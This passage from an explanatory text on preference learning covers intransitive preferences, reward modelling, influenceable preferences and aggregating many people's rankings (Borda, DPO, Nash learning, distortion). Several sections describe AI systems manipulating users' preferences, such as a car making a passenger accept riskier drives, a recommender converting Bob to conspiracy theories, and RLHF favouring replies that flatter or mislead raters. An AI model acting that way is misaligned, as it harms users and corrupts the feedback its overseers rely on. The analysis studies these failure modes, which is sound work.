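If she makes each choice 80% of the time, the sum is 2.4, and changing her mind between transitive rankings can't explain it. In 2011, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober applied tests of this kind to Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the datasets were consistent with transitive preferences. Strong evidence of a stable cycle in one person is therefore rarer than the early literature suggested, though such cycles may still exist.

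### What an agent can do about a cycle

No reward function can reproduce a cycle of preferences. If a person chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 80% of the time, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three options the same return. The fitted returns imply that she is indifferent, although she has a clear preference in every pair.

One response is to show her the cycle and let her correct it. The standard argument for this is the money pump. If she holds *c*, she will pay a cent to swap it for *b*, another to swap *b* for *a*, and a third to swap *a* for *c*. She then has *c* again and is three cents poorer. Many people who see this want to change one of their answers, and the exact conditions then apply to the revised ordering. But the agent has to accept whichever answer she changes, and her choice may depend on which comparison it showed her last.

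Another response is to reproduce her choice frequencies. A preference model can assign each pair its own probability, such as 80% for *a* over *b*, without scoring the options separately. This describes her choices accurately but doesn't tell the agent what to do when all three options are available, since for each one there is another she usually prefers. It also includes her careless mistakes in what the agent should match.

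Rodemann and colleagues would impose transitivity from the start. They point out that people who choose in cycles often fully accept transitivity as a rule of rationality, and that cycles occur mainly when there are many options or the situation keeps changing. They infer that a cycle reflects limited understanding, so an agent that learned it would copy the person's confusion instead of serving her interests.

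They recommend a method that Jansen and colleagues published in 2022. After every answer, the program works out which other preferences follow by transitivity, and it never asks about those pairs. If she prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, it records that she prefers *a* to *c*, so the resulting ordering can't contain a cycle.

This method hides cycles without resolving them. Someone may have the cycle *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c* ≻ *a*. If the program asks first about *a* and *b*, then about *b* and *c*, it infers that *a* is her favourite. If it asks first about *b* and *c*, then about *c* and *a*, it infers that her favourite is *b*. The order of the questions determines the result, and she never gets the chance to notice. A single careless answer can also lead the program to infer wrong preferences for pairs it never checks. Asking a few of the skipped questions would reveal both problems.

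Rodemann and colleagues also offer experimental support for using rules rather than observed behaviour, but it is hard to apply here. They compared two ways of choosing words from GPT-2 XL, an old language model. The first scored higher on coherence and variety (89.7 to 82.2), and the second scored higher on similarity to human writing (87.2 to 82.8). Human judges found the first method's text more coherent 66% of the time and more fluent 59% of the time. This is evidence that imitating what people write is a poor way to give them what they prefer to read. But the experiment relies on observed human preferences, which are the kind of evidence Rodemann and colleagues warn against.

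An agent can still reasonably impose transitivity when a person's preference cycle is weak or the options are nearly equal, because she loses little whichever of her answers it overrides. When the cycle is strong and the options matter to her, the agent has more reason to show her the conflict.

### Matching a moving target

Even a complete and transitive ordering may change over time. We write ≽ₜ for the person's ordering at time *t*, and we have to specify *t* when we say that the agent's ordering matches hers.

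Suppose a nervous passenger's returns are 10 for success, 0 for idle and −190 for a crash, so she accepts a crash risk of up to 5%. The car's reward function is the same except that it gives −50 for a crash, so the car accepts a risk of up to 1 in 6. An engineer could remove this mismatch by changing the car's reward function. But the car could also remove it by taking her on risky drives that happen to end well, until she too accepts 1 in 6. They would then rank every gamble the same way, and the distance between their reward functions would be zero. Both would accept a drive with a 10% crash risk, which has an expected return of −10 under her original reward function.

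In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model changing preferences with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. At each step, the person has a cognitive state θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects her evaluations. Each θ has its own reward function *R*<sub>θ</sub>. The agent's action influences both the next state of the world and the next θ. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

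In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out opposed to the theories and values each showing at −100. After one showing he becomes a conspiracy theorist and values each further showing at 100. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his original views. Bob's original self would never want him to see this content, even after he became a conspiracy theorist, while his conspiracy-theorist self would always want him to see it.

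Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 and there are three steps. If Bob evaluates each step with the preferences he has at the time, showing him conspiracy theories throughout scores

$$-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$$

so the system converts him. If only his final preferences count, the same policy scores 300. If only his initial preferences count, it scores −300, and the system leaves him alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, his initial preferences favour keeping him one forever, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind.

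Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which preferences count, each of which amounts to a different notion of alignment:

| Notion | Preferences that evaluate each step | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Favours making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person ends with | Ignores earlier objections, so even one step of manipulation can be worthwhile |
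| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Can lock them in, or make the person miserable later |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at that step without the system | Gives up on improving natural change, and can still favour influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at that step, provided the system leaves their natural development unchanged | Often allows little except doing nothing |
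| Myopic reward | Those at that step, with no planning ahead | Makes the system less capable, and can still favour influence |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Often allows only doing nothing |

The initial-reward notion is flawed because it can lead a system to change a person's preferences, even though the system ignores the preferences that result. Carroll and colleagues adapt a counterexample from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he becomes one, he will hate it. A system that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

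The myopic notion fails because some kinds of influence are rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a user's attention at once and loses her trust later, so a system that never looks ahead will always use it. A system that looks further ahead takes the lost trust into account, but it also gains a reason to use slower kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of problems with two reward functions and a change that can't be undone. In these problems, if the long-run average real-time reward is higher after changing the person than it could ever be without changing her, a system that plans far enough ahead will change her.

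Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which requires a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that meet this requirement, the system must pick one that no other policy improves on under one reward function without doing worse under another. For Bob, the only such policy is to do nothing. That seems right, but the same numbers could describe a system that coaches Bob and whose action is to take him running, which he hates until he has tried it. ParetoUD would still forbid the first run. As Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, the mathematics alone doesn't show which influence is legitimate.

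They also match these notions to current methods. Maximizing clicks in a recommender system resembles optimizing real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training language models on human comparisons resembles optimizing final reward, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. The comparison is loose, but it explains why a method that isn't designed to change people can still favour replies that do. The model also simplifies a great deal by assuming that an engineer knows every reward function a person might have and how each action would change her.

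### Limits on how preferences may change

Some experimental evidence indicates that systems change the people who use them, though not all of it concerns preferences. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users, which shifted the emotions they expressed in their own posts. This changed what users expressed, and perhaps their mood, but not clearly what they wanted. In another study, researchers randomly assigned people to deactivate Facebook before the 2018 US elections. Those who did followed less news, became less politically polarized and reported greater well-being. Afterwards they also valued Facebook less, so using it had apparently sustained part of their wish to use it.

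Kanwal and Tran think that influence of this kind is unavoidable and often good, as in education. They criticize ParetoUD for recommending inaction too often, and propose that a system should improve a person's well-being subject to limits on how it changes her:

- Inner coherence: it shouldn't create lasting conflict between her immediate wants, her goals, her identity and her values.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end, she should approve of what happened.
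- Bounded influence: her preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under a baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity: it shouldn't make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Reflective endorsement would not protect Bob, because once he is a conspiracy theorist he approves of having become one. Inner coherence might not either, since a committed believer can be less conflicted than a doubter. Epistemic integrity protects him, as long as the system can tell the theories are false. It would also allow the coach to take him running, which makes the proposal more discriminating than ParetoUD.

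Bounded influence could also protect him, but that depends on the baseline and the size of the limit, both of which Kanwal and Tran leave open. They suggest that the right baseline may be doing little in some settings and a human tutor in others, and they accept that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline when a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

Their formula for influence also has a gap. It measures the distance between the person's average preferences under the system's policy π and under the baseline π₀:

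$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

Suppose θ is a position on a political scale from −1 to 1, and a moderate user would stay at 0 under the baseline. A system that pushes her to −1 or 1 with equal probability leaves the average at 0, so the formula gives an influence of zero. Comparing the whole distribution of θ under the two policies, as Carroll and colleagues do in their definition of influence, would detect this influence.

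## Several people with different orderings

Training data usually come from many people. Developers pool their answers and fit one reward function, often without regard to who gave which answer. The training method then constructs "the human ordering" from the pooled answers, so no single person's ordering is the one to match.

### A majority cycle

Ana, Ben and Chloe share a car to work and can take the motorway, the coast road or the village road. Their rankings are:

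- Ana: motorway ≻ coast ≻ village
- Ben: coast ≻ village ≻ motorway
- Chloe: village ≻ motorway ≻ coast

Ana and Chloe prefer the motorway to the coast road, Ana and Ben prefer the coast road to the village road, and Ben and Chloe prefer the village road to the motorway. The majority preferences form a cycle, although each colleague's ranking is a total preorder. Nobody has made a mistake, so seeing the cycle gives none of them a reason to change an answer.

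Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, without ties, a reward function can reproduce every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. They estimate that about 6% of the possible mixes of rankings of three options produce a cycle. If people rank responses at random, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. The same holds if some responses are more popular than others, as long as their popularity stays within fixed limits.

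People's rankings agree with each other more than random rankings do, so these probabilities are a poor guide to any particular dataset. A cycle among poor responses also has little effect on an agent that never produces them. But developers can't assume that a group of sensible people has a majority ordering.

Majority voting is only one way to combine rankings. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about all of them. With three or more options and at least two people, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a total preorder for the group while meeting three conditions:

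- Unanimity: if everyone strictly prefers *x* to *y*, so does the group.
- Independence: the group's ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on how each person ranks those two options.
- No dictator: there is no person whose strict preferences the group always adopts, whatever the others think.

Majority voting meets all three conditions, but it doesn't produce a total preorder from the colleagues' orderings. A fitted reward function always produces one, so it must violate at least one of the conditions. The theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. A rule that adds up how much each person cares can avoid this result, but only if strength of preference can be compared between people.

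### What pooled training builds by default

Suppose 51% of the people in a dataset rank three replies A ≻ B ≻ C, and 49% rank them B ≻ C ≻ A. Reply A beats each of the others by 51% to 49%. But if each pair appears equally often in the training data, a fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks B first. The best-fitting scores are about 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C. The model therefore predicts that 67% of people prefer B to A, but only 49% do.

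This happens because the best fit makes each reply's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. (If the model predicted too few wins for B, raising B's score would improve the fit.) A reply with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the scores must follow the order of the actual wins. Adding up each reply's share of the vote against the other two gives

$$A: 0.51+0.51=1.02, \qquad B: 0.49+1=1.49, \qquad C: 0.49+0=0.49$$

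Ranking the options by these totals is a voting rule called the Borda count. B comes first because everyone prefers it to C, while only narrow majorities prefer A to B and A to C.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove the general result in *Distributional Preference Learning*, assuming unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a program that can give any option any score. They add a small penalty on large scores so that there is a single best fit.

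The Borda count violates Arrow's independence condition. Without reply C, it would have ranked A first for the same people. The result also depends on how often C appears. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that the implicit reward in DPO ranks responses by how often they win against the responses in the dataset. If both replies in each pair are drawn independently, A comes first when C makes up less than 2% of the draws, and B comes first when C makes up more. Collecting more data won't remove this effect.

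To see how common such changes might be, Shirali and colleagues estimated the rewards of different political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer option was sampled could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes a partial remedy that reweights the Bradley–Terry fit to make it robust to near-copies of a response.

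Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If the 51% falsely report A ≻ C ≻ B, the totals become 1.02 for A, 1.00 for C and 0.98 for B. The fitted reward then ranks A, their true first choice, highest, but only because they misreported the order of B and C.

Pooling can cause similar trouble when the data mix comparisons made by different criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a dataset in which raters chose the more helpful reply in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. They tested reward functions on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward function trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for one trained on both kinds.

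Their remedy fits a range of scores for each reply and judges the reply by the low end of that range, so disagreement counts against the reply. This reduced the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. This caution makes sense for dangerous answers, but on matters of taste it would penalize a reply just for dividing opinion.

### What an agent for a group could aim for

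Researchers have proposed several replacements for the Borda count. They give different results for the group split 51% to 49%:

| Target | Result | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity only | Any ranking with B above C | Every strict preference that all share | Any requirement on disputed pairs |
| Highest average utility | A or B, depending on how much people care | All the exact conditions, with average utility as the reward | Agreement with the majority |
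| Majority winner | Always A | The majority's best option, if it has one | Strength of preference, and any answer when a cycle leaves no winner |
| Nash learning | Always A | No other policy wins more than half the time | A ranking of all policies |
| Proportional output | A 51% of the time, B 49% | Some share for each person's favourite | The same best policy as any individual in a divided group |
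| Separate agents | A for the 51%, B for the 49% | All the exact conditions, for each person | A single policy for everyone |

Unanimity, which requires ranking one option above another whenever everyone prefers it, is the weakest target, and Knox uses it to find faults in reward functions. The Borda count always satisfies unanimity when each option can be given any score, because an option that everyone prefers to another wins more comparisons. But Ge, Halpern and colleagues show in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that Bradley–Terry fitting can fail basic voting conditions when the reward must be a weighted sum of an option's features.

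*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the failures include ranking two options in the opposite order from everyone in the data. The proof uses two options with almost identical features. The model predicts a nearly random choice between them whatever its weights, so ranking them correctly barely improves the fit, and the program sets the weights to suit other pairs. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes an algorithm that violates unanimity and majority preferences less often than the linear Bradley–Terry fit does.

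### Average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example that favors average utility. A chatbot advises students on university admissions, and most of its users have high incomes. These users would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. For the minority who need the grant, knowing about it may determine whether they can afford to study. Pooled comparisons teach the chatbot to leave the information out, although including it has higher average utility.

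Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count and average utility give the same order if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, under a mild condition on that distribution. The grant violates the same-distribution condition because it divides people far more than most advice does. They also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from error-free, anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data, because the same 80% to 20% split could come from a majority that hardly cares or from one that cares a great deal.

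Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy for everyone should maximize average reward. A person's comparisons don't change if we add a constant to all her rewards, so the group's ranking shouldn't change either. This rules out, for example, maximizing the reward of whoever is worst off, because adding 10 to all of Ana's rewards could change who that is. Under weak technical conditions, only weighted sums remain, and equal weight for each person is the natural choice. However, the unit of each person's reward comes from the preference model. If Ana answers more consistently than Ben, the model gives her larger differences in reward, so she has more influence on the average.

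In one of their examples, three equally common types of reader assign these rewards to summaries:

| Reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

If each type of person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, the medium option beats each alternative in 50.3% of comparisons. DPO therefore ranks it highest, although it has the lowest average reward.

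If representatives of all three types judge the same pair, a program can recover the average by using only the cases in which they agree. For long against medium, the differences in reward are 3, −1 and −1. The odds that all three choose long, compared with all three choosing medium, are

$$e^{3}\times e^{-1}\times e^{-1} = e^{1} \approx 2.7$$

Long therefore wins 73% of the unanimous answers, as it should given its higher average. But the three agree on this pair only about 9% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method in a broad class of direct training methods must discard all disagreements to reliably find the best policy. A developer can avoid discarding them by fitting a separate reward function for each type and averaging the functions, but this requires training and storing more models.

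One test of the unanimous-answer method used Llama-3-8B and three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length texts. The method raised agreement with the true average reward from 89.6% under ordinary pooled training to 93.9% for reward functions, and from 67.4% to 71.7% for policies trained directly. The simulation drew answers for each pair until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

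### Majority winners and Nash learning

An option that beats every other option by majority vote is a Condorcet winner, after another eighteenth-century French theorist. In the group split 51% to 49%, it is A. The three colleagues have none. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a target that exists in both cases. Their program learns the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to another, without giving either response a score of its own. It then looks for a policy that does well against every rival:

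$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here *P*(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a random person prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. In this game, two players each choose a policy, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing policy alone. Because the game is symmetric, a response from the equilibrium policy is preferred at least half the time to one from any other policy.

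For the colleagues, let the car take the motorway, coast road and village road with probabilities *m*, *c* and *v*. Its win rate against a rival that always takes one road is:

- Motorway: 1/2 + (*v* − *c*)/6
- Coast road: 1/2 + (*m* − *v*)/6
- Village road: 1/2 + (*c* − *m*)/6

These are all at least one half only if *v* ≥ *c* ≥ *m* ≥ *v*, so all three probabilities must be one third. Each colleague then gets their favourite road a third of the time and their least favourite a third of the time. The policy isn't optimal for any of them, but no other policy would beat it in a vote.

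Munos and colleagues think such a mixture reflects a divided population better than a single response does. In their example of a cycle, three types of people each make up about a third of the population. If one type's share rises from just below a third to just above it, a policy that maximizes a fitted reward switches from always giving one response to always giving another. With a change of one percentage point either way, the Nash policy still gives each of the three responses with a probability between 32% and 35%.

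This gradual change depends on there being no Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when a Condorcet winner exists. A Condorcet winner can exist even when some of the other responses form a cycle. For the group split 51% to 49%, Nash learning always gives A, which the 49% rank last. If two percent of the people switched sides, it would always give B. Liu and colleagues also show that, in their random model, the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks towards zero as the number of responses grows, and they count this in favour of Nash learning. This result is least reassuring where a modest majority consistently prefers one response, which is also where a minority most needs protection.

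In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) split a group's preferences into a part that a reward function can represent and a part that it can't. They describe each pair of responses by the log-odds that the first is preferred to the second, which must change sign when the two swap places. They represent each response as a point in a feature space. The log-odds then divide in exactly one way into the difference between the two responses' scores and a cyclic part that averages to zero for every response.

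For example, suppose the log-odds are 1 for A over B, 3 for B over C and 1 for C over A, which correspond to majorities of 73%, 95% and 73%. A response's score is its average log-odds against all three responses, counting zero against itself. The scores are 0 for A, 2/3 for B and −2/3 for C. Subtracting the differences in score from the log-odds leaves a pure cycle, with log-odds of 5/3 for A over B, B over C and C over A.

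Huang and colleagues build a preference model with a score part and a cyclic part. They train a policy towards the Nash equilibrium, starting with the scores and gradually adding the cyclic part. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, their model improved on both a Bradley–Terry model and an earlier cyclic model, by 1.23% for Gemma-2B-it. This gain is small, and it might come from the model's greater flexibility even if people's preferences contain few real cycles.

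Like the Borda count, the scores depend on which other responses are included, so they aren't a neutral group ordering either. Adding a fourth response that loses heavily to A but narrowly to B would raise A's score more than B's, even if everyone's preferences among the original three stayed the same.

### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far training on comparisons can fall short of the best average utility. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it learns, in the worst case over all populations. They assume everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person follows a Bradley–Terry model in which the log-odds of choosing one response over another are β times the difference in their utilities. With β = 5, someone whose utilities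 for two responses are 1 and 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

If each person makes only one comparison, even unlimited data can't guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many options. For β = 5, this is about 2.5. To see why, suppose 9.2% of people give one special response a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The remaining 90.8% give the special response 0 and every other response 0.04. The minority almost always choose the special response, and the majority choose it 45% of the time, so overall it wins half its comparisons. The other responses also split evenly against each other. Every contest in the data is a tie, but the special response has an average utility of 0.092 and the others 0.036. No method can tell which response is special, and a random guess among many will almost certainly miss it.

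Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee in this setting, even when the policy has to stay close to a starting model. Ordinary RLHF does worse. For large β, its distortion is between about β and a multiple of β² when the policy can move freely, but it can grow exponentially with β when the policy has to stay near the starting model. This exponential growth happens if most comparisons involve a response the policy can hardly ever use. The fitted scores then reflect how the other responses do against that one, which can be a poor guide to choosing among them.

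These are worst cases, and the ratio depends on where the utility scale's zero is set. If everyone's utilities in the example rose by 1, nobody's answers would change, but the ratio would fall from 2.5 to about 1.05. The result is less reliable as an estimate of how much real users lose than as evidence that Nash learning is more robust than RLHF.

### Sharing the output or dividing the users

When a group is split 51% to 49%, both RLHF and Nash learning can always produce the response that one side prefers. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) aim for each response to appear roughly as often as people rank it first. They prove that no method can guarantee even a minimum proportional share and also always pick the Condorcet winner, the response that a majority prefers to each alternative. In the split group, always picking that winner leaves the 49% with no share.

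Pairwise comparisons set an upper limit on the share of people who rank a response first, though they don't reveal the exact share. If 49% prefer B to A, at most 49% can rank B first. Kim and colleagues take the lowest such limit for each response and make the output probabilities proportional to these limits. For A, B and C, the limits are 0.51, 0.49 and 0, so the policy outputs A 51% of the time and B 49%. If a group's true share of the population is *w*, misreporting can't raise its favourite's probability above (1 + *w*)/2.

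One test used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The RLHF policy beat a random recommendation about 78% of the time and the Nash learning policy about 77%, but both policies never recommended some films that people ranked first. The proportional policy beat a random recommendation only 60% of the time, but it recommended every film at a rate that was at least 49% of the share of people who ranked that film first.

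Proportional output suits questions of taste or opinion, where hearing several views has some value, but it is a bad rule for safety. If 1% of people rank a crash first, a proportional policy may cause one on purpose. The method also uses only people's first choices, so it can't distinguish a minority favourite that others tolerate from one they hate.

If each person has a separate agent, nobody has to compromise. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example in which half the users get a utility of 1 from one response and 0 from another, and the other half have the opposite utilities. Any single policy has an average utility of 1/2. Giving each user the response they prefer raises the average to 1.

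A chatbot rarely has enough answers from one person to learn her whole ordering, so Brodkey and colleagues work with groups. They assume that a developer lists the groups in advance and can see which ones a user belongs to. Because the groups may overlap, the developer cannot just train one policy for each. Their algorithm uses one comparison per person to learn a policy that depends on a user's group memberships. With enough data, every group gets the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. The guarantee is stronger for groups whose members share a favourite, but small groups need a larger dataset.

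In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the algorithm's distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. This is encouraging, though a choice of coffee affects only the person drinking it. If group membership is unrelated to what people want, the algorithm's guarantee is no better than a single policy's.

Separate agents also work only if people can have different outcomes. A chatbot can give each user a different summary, but Ana, Ben and Chloe are in the same car. Their agent has to choose one road each morning, and if it takes turns following each person's preference, each of them will spend some mornings on the road they like least.
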